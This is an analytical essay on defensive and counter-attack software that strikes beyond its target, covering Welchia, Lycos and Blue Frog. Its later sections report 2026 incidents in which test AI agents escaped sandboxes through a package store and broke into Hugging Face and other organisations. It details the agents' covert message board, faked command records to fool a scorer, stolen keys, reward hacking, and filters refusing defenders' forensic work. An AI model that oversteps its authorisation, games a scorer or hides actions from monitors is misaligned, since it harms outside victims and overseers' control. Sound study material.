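Time is one example of how simulators differ from real networks. In a typical simulator, the attacker and the defender take turns, and restoring a machine takes one step and always works. On real networks, as Hicks and colleagues note, actions overlap and take anything from seconds to many minutes. The order of turns alone makes a large difference. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker always moved first, an average of 0.90 machines were compromised under the simple reward and 5.65 under the elaborate one. When Bates and colleagues randomised the order, so that the attacker could sometimes act twice in a row, the averages rose to 6.91 and 13.24.

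An episode also ends, usually after a fixed number of steps, and the next one starts with a clean network, which undoes any damage the defender caused. If a policy wipes a machine just before the end, the episode is over before a user can return the next morning and find unsaved work gone. Real intruders may also wait for months, far longer than any episode.

Some simulators give the defender information that no real defender could have, such as whether an intruder controls a particular machine. Hicks and colleagues call these "magic" observations. Once deployed, a defender that has learned to rely on them will have to act on ordinary alerts, many of them false. If its operator lets it keep learning from the live network, it also becomes vulnerable to drift and poisoning.

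The gap between training and real use remains mostly unmeasured. Hicks and colleagues report that Dstl had some success in moving a defender from a simulator to a real system, but that it took a great deal of engineering. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) stated that autonomous defence agents were "still not used in practice", so there was then no record of how they affected people who depended on a network. The Cyber Grand Challenge offers one rough measure, from hand-built systems in an artificial setting. Shellphish expected fewer than 2% of its patches to cause trouble, and 22% did.

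An operator could narrow the gap by connecting a trained defender to a live network and recording the actions it chooses without carrying them out. Staff could then check how many of the machines it wanted to restore were healthy, and what their users were doing at the time. Within days, this would reveal a threshold as low as 5.5%. The test would not show how an attacker would respond to the defender, or what the defender would do on a network that its own actions had changed.

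## Counter-attack programs that strike beyond their target

A company can test trained defensive software on its own network because it knows which machines are there and can undo much of any damage. It loses both advantages with software that is sent to other people's computers to repair them or to strike back at the source of an attack.

Software that only blocks is easier to limit than software that strikes outward. If a mail filter wrongly rejects messages, staff can correct it because it runs on their own server. A program that strikes outward acts on machines where its operator has no account, no record of what else is running and no way to send a correction. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file because every sensor fetched its content from CrowdStrike's servers, but the copies of a worm usually have no such link to their author. Schneier (2005), in *Benevolent Worms*, remarked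 that every administrator who distributes software automatically has wrecked hundreds of machines at the press of a button, and that self-propagating systems "don't even let you shut them down when you find the problem".

### Welchia, August 2003

A worm called Blaster appeared on 11 August 2003 and spread through a flaw in RPC, a Windows service that lets programs on different computers call on each other. Microsoft had published a patch a month earlier, but many computers did not have it. Four days later, a member of a security mailing list suggested writing another worm that would use the same flaw, remove Blaster, install the patch and move on to other computers. Schmehl (2003), a university security officer, objected that users would then have to learn that some worms were bad and others good.

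On 18 August somebody released a worm that matched the proposal almost exactly. Antivirus companies called it Welchia or Nachi. Its author remained unknown, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

According to an analysis of the code in the trade journal Virus Bulletin (2003), each copy began with the block of 65,536 internet addresses that its host belonged to. It sent every address a ping, a short message that checks whether a machine is there, and attacked any machine that answered. It then tried three neighbouring blocks, one block from a list of 76 that belonged mostly to Chinese organisations, and finally 65,536 addresses chosen at random. Each machine it broke into connected back to the attacking machine and downloaded the worm. The new copy stopped Blaster, deleted its file, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer.

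The worm's repair was unreliable. According to F-Secure, an antivirus company, the worm looked for the patch in only four language versions, so a German or French computer would have been infected without getting a suitable patch. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that the worm installed the patch improperly, which could leave the computer open to the same attack and interfere with the genuine patch later. Windows' event log recorded the patch as installed, but the list of installed programs did not show it, so whether a computer appeared patched depended on where an administrator looked.

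Welchia was programmed to remove itself in 2004, but Virus Bulletin's analysts found that it checked the date only when it started. An infected computer that nobody restarted over the new year would therefore go on attacking others. F-Secure pointed out that administrators could remove the worm early by setting the computer's clock to 2004 and restarting.

Whether Welchia's author meant well is disputed. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, described the worm as having opened a back door on infected machines, and thought it installed the patch to keep rival worms out. Mueller (2003) had argued that the supposed back door was only the channel through which the worm sent commands to its next victim. Virus Bulletin's analysis describes it the same way, so Mueller was probably right on that point. Welchia's expiry date would also be an odd choice for somebody who wanted to keep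 control of the machines.

### The Navy's network

At 3:05 p.m. on the day of its release, Welchia struck the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which a contractor, EDS, ran for about 97,000 users. The Navy's antivirus software had Blaster's signature and had kept that worm out. The Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused trouble, and planned to install it that week. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's managers, said of this caution, "usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you" (Route Fifty, *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl*).

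By the Navy's account, Welchia disrupted a network that had no Blaster infections for it to remove. The worm infected any machine it could get into, whether or not Blaster was already on it.

The Welchia worm's pings used up so much of the Navy Marine Corps Intranet's capacity that staff and outside services could hardly communicate. French (2003) reported in *Virus hits Navy Marine Corps Intranet* that EDS struggled to send out the new antivirus signature over the congested network. Computers at some small, remote sites could not download it, and EDS sent people to repair them, according to Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI*. Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003) quoted a help desk message telling users that the update would restart their computers and that they might lose unsaved work.

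Reports of the damage vary widely. An EDS spokesman told IT World Canada that the network never went down and that users had only intermittent delays with outside email and some shared drives. Route Fifty reported that web services nearly stopped on 50,000 computers, about half the network. Kennedy, in *Navy command engages in info warfare campaign*, put the share affected at about two thirds of some 100,000 computers. Nicholas Weaver (2003), a security researcher at Berkeley, passed on a report that three quarters of the network had been unusable.

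EDS had a reason to prefer the mildest description, because it could earn up to $10 million a year if the network did well in security tests. But the figures may also measure different things, since a computer that never caught the worm could still lose its email when infected machines elsewhere filled the network with pings.

The estimates of how long the disruption lasted are closer together. EDS counted about 5,000 affected computers on the morning of 21 August, and by the next day the network was about 95% operational. Vice Admiral Richard Mayo, who commanded the Navy's network warfare force, said that clearing the worm took about two days and called this an endorsement of having one central network. His claim is reasonable, because once the signature existed, EDS could send it to nearly every machine it managed. The worm's author could not have corrected the faulty scanner in the same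 way.

Other organisations had the same trouble. In *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003), a Symantec director said that the worm was stopping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, and that they had to disinfect computers one desk at a time. The RPC patch alone did not keep Welchia out, since it could also get in through a flaw in Microsoft's web server.

### The visa checks

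In September, Welchia infected computers at the US State Department. The department issues no visa until it has checked the applicant against CLASS, a database of known and suspected criminals and terrorists. CLASS was unavailable from noon to 9 p.m. one Tuesday, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*.

The department gave conflicting explanations. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* quoted a message to embassies that blamed "a virus found in the system", and a spokesperson told InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* that staff had detected the worm in CLASS. Another spokeswoman, Mary Swann, denied this, saying that the worm had infected only ordinary office computers in Washington and that CLASS was down solely because the department had quarantined the network it used.

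Swann's version is more detailed, and the message to embassies went out while staff were still working out what had happened. But the department had invested heavily in CLASS and had reason to deny that a worm had got into it. If Swann was right, the department's own defensive measure stopped the visa checks, in response to a worm supposedly meant to repair computers. An embassy spokeswoman in Seoul called the outage short and not a major problem, as interviews went ahead and only decisions had to wait.

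Welchia is strong evidence about two elements of the pattern, authority to act without approval and harm that is hard to stop, but it provides little evidence about the others. It was not a commercial product, and it did not learn, so every copy followed the same fixed steps until it expired. Nobody knows who released it, so it is unclear whether the Navy was on its author's side. The Navy can at most be called a neutral party, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's definition of cyber friendly fire also covers.

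A later version removed another worm, MyDoom. According to Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004), this version appeared on 12 February 2004, the day the original MyDoom was already due to stop spreading.

### The argument over defensive worms

Three days after Welchia appeared, Weaver wrote that the Navy's experience "should be the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. People had tried them before. eWeek's *Security Experts Decry Good Worm* reports that in 2001 the Cheese worm was meant to repair Linux computers infected by another worm, and that Code Blue was meant to protect web servers from Code Red.

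*Up With Good Worms* (Rapoza, 2003) argued for beneficial worms four months before Welchia. It proposed that a trusted security body write them, submit the code to peer review, and build in an expiry date and a traffic limit. It did not defend anonymous worms such as Cheese. Criminals controlled networks of tens of thousands of hijacked computers, most of which had holes that their owners could have patched months or years earlier. Rapoza argued that these owners had given up responsibility for their machines and could no longer insist that others keep out, just as a person with SARS, then spreading in Asia, could not refuse quarantine. Rapoza also argued that there would be time to test a worm properly, because most attacks used old holes.

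Martha Stansell-Gamm, who headed the US Justice Department's computer crime section, replied in eWeek's *Good Worms Not Mature* (2003) that the law depends on permission, and that careless maintenance does not amount to permission. Otherwise, anyone could lawfully alter the data on a badly kept computer. She argued that officials can quarantine people only under objective standards and with legal authority, which is mostly local, whereas a worm crosses borders. She suggested that internet providers could instead get their customers' consent to security changes through their terms of service. She left open whether a good worm could be safe, and called for serious technical study.

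In 2006, Weaver and Ellis simulated a harmful worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines, with each copy trying 200 random addresses a second. Once the harmful worm had infected a set share of the machines, they released an equally fast defensive worm from one machine. When that share was 0.1% or more, the defensive worm had a negligible effect. At 0.01%, it protected less than 3% of the machines in the median run.

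There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so at first each copy of the harmful worm finds a new victim about every 72 seconds, and the number of copies doubles about every 50 seconds. The worm infects its first 30 machines, or 0.01% of the vulnerable total, in about four minutes, and half the total in about 15 minutes. If one copy of a defensive worm is released when there are already 30 harmful copies, and both worms spread at the same rate, the defensive worm will on average reach only about one machine in 31 first. Even if both were released at the same moment, the defensive worm would save only half.

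Nobody can write and test a worm in four minutes, so the defender would need one ready in advance and software to launch it. Weaver and Ellis noted that the best worm detectors of the time still raised a false alarm a little more than once a day. Releasing a worm across the internet by mistake every day would be far worse than most attacks it was meant to stop.

This defeats the idea of a race, but not Rapoza's proposal, which was to fix old holes before anyone used them. The objection to that proposal is about control. A proposal called Nematodes would confine a worm by giving it a map of the addresses it may attack. But many organisations use the same private address ranges, so if an infected laptop travels from one company's office to another's, the worm may reach addresses that its map allows and start breaking into the second company's machines. A wrong entry in the map would also spread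 with the worm, whereas in an ordinary scanning tool it would affect only the machines on that entry. The alternative is to put a permission token on each computer the worm may enter. Weaver and Ellis replied that anybody who can install a token can also install a program that receives patches directly, which is faster and reaches only the machines that have it.

Schneier made a similar point in 2003 and again in 2008. Good software distribution lets people choose what to install, stop an installation and see what is installed where, but adding any of these features to a worm makes it spread less well.

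These objections leave Rapoza's main worry unanswered. Patch programs help machines that somebody manages, but the hijacked computers in criminal networks are often unmanaged. Weaver and Ellis also conceded that neither method can reliably recover a machine that an intruder has taken over and defended. eWeek's *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea* accepted that leaving such computers alone lets them attack innocent people. It concluded, however, that any action without the owner's consent should come from a government, and added that hijacked machines are spread over many countries.

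Welchia is less conclusive evidence than Weaver suggested. It caused most of its damage by scanning too fast, which a careful author could have avoided with the traffic limit Rapoza had asked for. But peer review seems much less likely to predict how a patch and a forced restart would affect millions of unfamiliar computers. The Navy did not trust Microsoft's own patch without weeks of testing, even on a network it could inspect.

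### Lycos Europe's screensaver, 2004

A program can also counter-attack without breaking into anything, by sending a target excessive traffic. In late November 2004, the web company Lycos Europe released a screensaver called Make Love Not Spam. When a volunteer's computer was idle, the screensaver repeatedly requested pages from websites advertised in spam. Lycos aimed to slow these sites down and raise their owners' bandwidth bills until spam was no longer profitable.

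As a safeguard, Lycos staff picked the targets by hand from existing blacklists and checked that they belonged to spammers, according to Virus Bulletin's *Lycos turns hippy on spam* (2004). The service also ran a "health check" on the target servers. A spokesman told InformationWeek, in *Lycos Europe To Spammers*, that the campaign was legal. He said it was not a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with traffic until it is unreachable, because it would always leave a site at least 5% of its bandwidth. In the same article, a lawyer who advised an anti-spam group called the campaign "a flagrant violation of U.S. law".

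BetaNews' *Lycos Pulls Anti-Spam Screensaver* (2004) reported that, within days, two of the targeted servers had apparently gone offline under the flood of traffic. Lycos denied having shut down any site. The reports do not prove that the screensaver was responsible, but a limit meant to keep the servers online would be hard to enforce, because Lycos could measure how fast a server answered but could not control its other visitors or anyone else attacking it.

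The campaign also backfired on Lycos and its volunteers. Netcraft's *Lycos ends antispam effort, denies downing spam sites* reported that major network providers had blocked the campaign's website, apparently as early as 30 November. Someone also added malicious code to the screensaver file, according to Virus Bulletin's *DDoS stunt over* (2004), so volunteers who installed it risked infecting their own computers. Lycos took the screensaver offline on 3 December and then ended the campaign, saying it had achieved its aims.

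The Lycos program was commercial software used against an adversary, and it sent requests without anyone approving each one. It did not adapt. Unlike Welchia, it was easy to stop, because Lycos controlled the list of targets and could halt the traffic centrally.

### Blue Frog, 2006

Blue Security, an Israeli company, let people register their email addresses on a "Do Not Intrude" list. Members installed a program called Blue Frog, which tracked the spam sent to those addresses and answered it in bulk. TechSpot's *Blue Security stops anti-spam operations* described this as spamming the spammers back. The company wanted to pressure spammers into removing its members from their mailing lists.

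In spring 2006 a spammer known as PharmaMaster fought back. Members received threatening messages telling them to leave the service, and so did people with no connection to Blue Security, The Register reported in an article reposted by Information Security News. A denial-of-service attack then hit the company's website. To tell subscribers what was happening, Blue Security changed its internet records to point its web address to its blog, which was hosted by Six Apart.

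On the evening of 2 May, a flood of traffic took down Six Apart's services, including TypePad and LiveJournal, which had more than 1.8 million blogs. iTnews' *Blue Security site recovers from attack* put the outage at nearly eight hours, while Bryant (2006), in *Six Apart Suffers Denial-of-Service Attack*, reported about 12 hours of limited access. Related attacks also disrupted five hosting providers and Tucows, a large internet company, according to Computerwoche's *Antispam firm says it was victim of attack*.

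Network operators accused Blue Security of passing its problem to somebody else. Wohlers posted the internet record that showed the company's address pointing at Six Apart, and complained that the company had given no warning. According to The Spam Diaries' *Blue Security DOS attack allegedly redirected to Six Apart* (2006), Blue Security answered that the attack on Six Apart began only after the redirection. But the timing would have been the same if the redirection had caused the attack. If the attackers' machines looked up Blue Security's address by name, the flood would have followed the change automatically, whereas if they used a fixed numerical address, somebody must have aimed at Six Apart deliberately. Eran Reshef, the chief executive, said it was a separate attack that the company had not expected, and conceded that the redirection may not have been the best idea.

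On either account, Six Apart's customers suffered from a dispute they had no part in. Blue Frog did not attack them, but the redirection was a deliberate defensive step that unintentionally harmed them, which makes it a fair example of cyber friendly fire.

Blue Security gave up two weeks later. Hours after it announced this, another attack took the company's farewell message and thousands more websites offline (Krebs, 2006, *Blue Security Kicked While It's Down*). Hitting back gave one spammer a reason to retaliate, and the company could not protect the bystanders.

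### Mistaken attribution

Recognizing hostile traffic is enough to block it, but a program that strikes back must also identify whose machine it is about to hit, and the traffic seldom shows this.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector is right 99% of the time when it reports that a machine is sending hostile traffic, and that one in five of the machines sending it belongs to the attacker while the rest are hijacked. Out of 100 counter-attacks, about 20 would hit the attacker's own machines, 79 would hit hijacked machines belonging to other victims, and one would hit a machine that sent no hostile traffic. A perfect detector would barely change this, because 80 of the 100 counter-attacks would still hit hijacked machines.

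Network operators raised this problem as soon as Lycos launched its screensaver. According to a message quoted by Corlett (2004), the company seemed to have overlooked that spammers hosted some of their websites on hijacked computers, used redirectors that forward visitors to other sites, and rapidly changed the numerical address behind a site's name. Spammers could also use other people's bandwidth for free, so a contest over bandwidth would be a "guaranteed loss".

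Checking targets by hand does not stop a counter-attack from hitting the wrong site, because the check is out of date as soon as the address changes. One change to Blue Security's DNS records pointed its domain name at Six Apart's servers. If a spammer had done the same with a name on Lycos's list, any screensaver that looked sites up by name would have flooded a company of the spammer's choice. Chung and Mok's allergy attack exploited a similar weakness to make a filter block its owner's customers, but a system that hits back can be made to attack anyone on the internet.

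An adversary might not need to control the site. Spam can advertise any address, so someone who wanted to shut down a rival's shop could send a million messages promoting it. A staff member who checked the site would find a real shop advertised by real spam, and could easily conclude that it belonged to a spammer.

The incentives make such mistakes more likely. When a filter blocks wrongly, the company that runs it usually suffers the harm, as it would from a missed attack. A mistaken counter-attack harms strangers instead, so a company that weighs only its own losses will strike too readily.

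Its errors will also rarely be reported. A customer whose email disappears eventually phones the company responsible, but the owner of a hijacked computer who notices a slower connection has no reason to suspect a screensaver. The same problem applies to the AI agents that reached real companies' systems during tests in 2026, since a company that never agreed to take part would not know whom to call.

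## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests in 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder using AI agents had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own and had been taking a hacking test in what was supposed to be an isolated environment.

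### How OpenAI's agents got out

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. An agent receives a program with a specific weakness and must exploit it to obtain a secret string, the flag. Some of the tasks are impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, cite an estimate that the intended attack cannot work on 30–40% of the programs. They investigated the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

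About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with attacks, because they would have kept the test from measuring the models' full ability.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI let the agents install software from an internal package store called Artifactory. The store had its own internet connection for fetching packages, and the agents got out through that connection.

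This began two months before the break-in. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and started leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand how significant the messages were.

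On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board and a route into the network, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator rights over it and took it offline. It repaired the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The repair also wiped the message board, but by the next day the agents had built a new one, with messages in folder names.

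### What METR and Redwood found

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal the answers. However, some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work to check that they had used the intended weakness. They therefore tried to make a false solution look genuine. Some groups of agents tried to swap the target program for an easier one, while others looked for ways to alter their own records or find out how the scorer worked.

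One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 other agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that could be traced to it. Some agents looked for recruits that had little working time left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but would teach the other agents something about the scorer.

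The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could contain clues about the scoring. On 10 July an agent posted login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded specially made datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential data and then to run the agents' commands. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part.

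The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI says they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code collections. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, after about two and a half days and some 17,600 recorded actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Activity had already dropped by then, partly because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs.

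None of this could have improved any score. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have submitted it days earlier.

Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. One stopped for that reason but resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, because it treated the post as authorisation. A few refused and left the board. OpenAI also found agents that rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, and some that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

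At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The fakes that investigators found were small, obvious trials. In every case they saw, the agents said they tampered with the records to fool the scorer, not people.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, could not query the research model, and had to leave out non-public information when OpenAI asked. OpenAI also restricted the inquiry to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. There were so many records that the investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were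 reading. The report's account of the motives of the agents under investigation may therefore be too charitable. Its counts are more reliable because the investigators could check them against the stored messages.

### OpenAI's own research computers

OpenAI discovered all this through a different episode. From 13 July, agents had turned back to the company's own network. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found materials that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to create new administrator credentials. They took control of a group of research computers and gained access to credentials for other internal services. They also opened connections that may have exposed part of the system to the internet.

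On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package store used to sign its credentials. Anyone with that key could create new administrator credentials at any time, so one agent's discovery could help other agents after its own run ended.

A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym tests. On 20 July, OpenAI removed traces left by its models, including 22 administrator accounts they had created. It reported that the whole family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

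Some effects outside OpenAI are still unknown. The start-up Parse found nearly a million shortened web links the agents had created to store pieces of data and programs, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. Other targets included a German online forum and the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI expected notifying everyone affected to take months.

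### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model broke into real organisations. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

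All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside contractor, Irregular. The instructions gave Claude a fictional target and said it had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. The instructions did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. An unreleased research model tested at length whether the internet it could see was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped the attack when it realised its mistake, but this may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most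 cases when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to bad conduct, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, explaining that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in whatever way allowed them to carry on, and to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

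The best evidence for this comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 record. Researchers edited what the model had seen to make it clearer that the internet was real, then reran it from that point. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had honestly misread its surroundings, it should have changed its behaviour as the evidence improved. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model single results from the incident, without the rest of the record, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system.

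Anthropic found no sign that the agents cooperated with each other or tried to conceal what they did. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, its newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The 30% rate may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

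Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In that case too, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Meta and Google have also acknowledged similar incidents, but these are less well documented than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. DT Next reports that they are much smaller than what is already known about OpenAI's agents. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, Fortune put the total at more than 100 incidents in which agents from major developers left their test environments and attacked outside organisations.

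### Defenders whom the models would not help

While Hugging Face was under attack, its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse what the intruder had done, but the models refused. The analysis required submitting the attacker's commands and asking how they worked, and the safety filters could not distinguish defenders doing this from attackers. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Hugging Face complained that the attacker was "bound by no usage policy" while filters blocked the company's own forensic work. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anybody can download, and ran it on their own computers.

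The filters' refusals are the part of this incident that most resembles a McAfee or Defender error, because defensive software classified a legitimate customer as hostile and acted without anyone's approval. The defenders had a workaround, so the harm was probably a delay. But the refusals came during an emergency, when requests were least likely to look ordinary, and loosening the filters would make the same help available to real intruders. The attacking agents ran without filters because OpenAI had switched them off for the test.

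### Poor containment, pursuit of the score, or misalignment

Some security specialists regard these events as ordinary human failures. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the Hugging Face break-in more a story about containment than about an attacker. Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), thought a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped a sandbox and attacked most networks in the same way. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

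Staff knew in late June that test agents were moving through the network, and let them continue. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its models in training but not in these tests. It has since estimated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents. Poor containment explains how the agents were able to reach other companies, but not why 700 of them attacked one.

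OpenAI puts much of the blame on reward hacking, in which an agent pursues a score literally, a problem also seen in simulated network defenders. It found that one of the training runs behind the research model had increasingly rewarded agents for probing hidden files and system settings. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed out that an agent in the July test received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating.

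The arithmetic behind Knox's point is simple. Suppose that a successful cheat earns 1 point, that the scorer deducts *c* points for a cheat it detects, and that an agent which correctly reports an impossible task earns *r*. If *q* is the chance that a cheat succeeds, then cheating pays when

*q* − (1 − *q*)*c* > *r*

In the July test, *c* and *r* were both zero, so any chance of success made cheating worthwhile. If *c* were 1 and *r* were 0.5, cheating would be worthwhile only if its chance of success, *q*, were above 75%. OpenAI has begun changing its training to reward a model for identifying a broken task or stopping safely. However, *q* would still be high if the detector missed most cheating.

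The agents did not learn from their scores during the July test, so the scoring could influence them only through habits from training. Scoring also does not explain well why some agents wrecked their own runs to help others learn about the scorer, since they gained nothing from doing so. Many of these agents had already seen the flag and considered their own tasks lost, so they gave up little, but they still had to put other agents' success ahead of stopping. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating came from training in which agents were supposed to work together, and spread to situations where they were not.

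The remaining view is that the models were misaligned, meaning they acted on aims or priorities their developers did not want. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI uses both terms, which are compatible because a model trained on a score that tolerates cheating can acquire a general willingness to break rules. Anthropic tested this by repeatedly rewarding a model for exploiting known loopholes, and the model became more willing to break rules in new simulations. Financiarul reports that in one hacking exercise it attacked systems outside its task to get the answers.

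The incidents are hard to explain as containment failures alone, because there is evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. Some of that evidence is the agents' own written reasoning, which Anthropic found unreliable in a case where it made Mythos 5 look innocent. But an admission that counts against the writer is more credible than an excuse, and a few agents refused, so the same models could act on that knowledge.

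Still, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in these records suggests that they sought power or freedom for its own sake. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym dropped more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software used with them in ChatGPT. The same model may therefore be much safer in one setting than in another, which is some comfort about its existing use but a reason for concern about moving it to a new one.

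### The six elements

| Element | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial origin | Only in part, since most ran on an unreleased research model | Mostly versions of models that Anthropic sells |
| New use | Little, since the developer was testing hacking ability on purpose | Little, for the same reason |
| Adaptation | Yes, within runs and between them | Yes, within each run |
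| Adversary | None | None |
| Acting without approval | Yes, far beyond what anyone had authorised | Yes, far beyond what anyone had authorised |
| Harm to the own side that is hard to stop | Yes, but most victims were outsiders | No, the victims were outsiders |

These cases involved much more adaptation than the antivirus errors and Welchia. OpenAI's agents changed their plans from hour to hour, passed on what they had learned, and restored their message board after staff removed it, even though the repair had closed the routes they had used before.

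Nobody was trying to provoke or mislead these agents, so the cases are weak evidence of how a real adversary would exploit them. The closest thing to an opponent was the scorer, and the agents had mostly imagined it. But other agents could mislead them. An agent that treats a stranger's "GO" as authorisation would probably also accept one from an intruder who had found the message board.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the formal test for loss of control in *The Missing Boundary* better than the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's definition of cyber friendly fire. The agents acted outside what OpenAI had authorised, with visible effects, and no safeguard interrupted them. It was not friendly fire in the laboratory's sense because OpenAI had not intended any action against a real network. The crash of the package store and the seizure of its research computers also harmed OpenAI itself.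 Hugging Face was not a complete outsider either, because OpenAI was one of its customers and had asked it on 17 July whether the unknown intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

Stopping the agents was fairly quick once staff decided to. The main difficulty was noticing the problem, as eleven days passed between the first message on the rebuilt board and the alert that led OpenAI to act. None of the agents is known to have resisted being shut down, so this was not the most severe degree of lost control. The fake command records are still a worrying step towards hiding from an overseer, because a technique developed to mislead an automated scorer would work just as well on a monitor that reads the same record.

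Anthropic found a related weakness in one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Similarly, the AI tool on Microsoft's forum confirmed Defender's false alarm because Defender's verdict was its only evidence.

### The argument about military AI cyber agents

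These models were taking tests, whereas Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider autonomous agents that armed forces would deploy as weapons. They argue that such weapons are technically feasible and, given rivalry between states and the nature of computer networks, could credibly lead to catastrophe. They propose political measures, defensive AI, and non-digital backups for essential services.

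The argument assumes that agents can break into defended networks without human direction and keep operating after their owners lose touch with them or try to stop them. It also assumes that agents can do lasting damage to systems such as power grids, and that states are willing to release them despite the danger to themselves.

The 2026 incidents strongly support the assumption about breaking in. OpenAI's agents used previously unreported flaws to break into a company that had its own security team, and no person told them to. The incidents also show that hundreds of copies of an agent can divide up an attack without anyone planning it, so a military designer would not have to build that ability from scratch.

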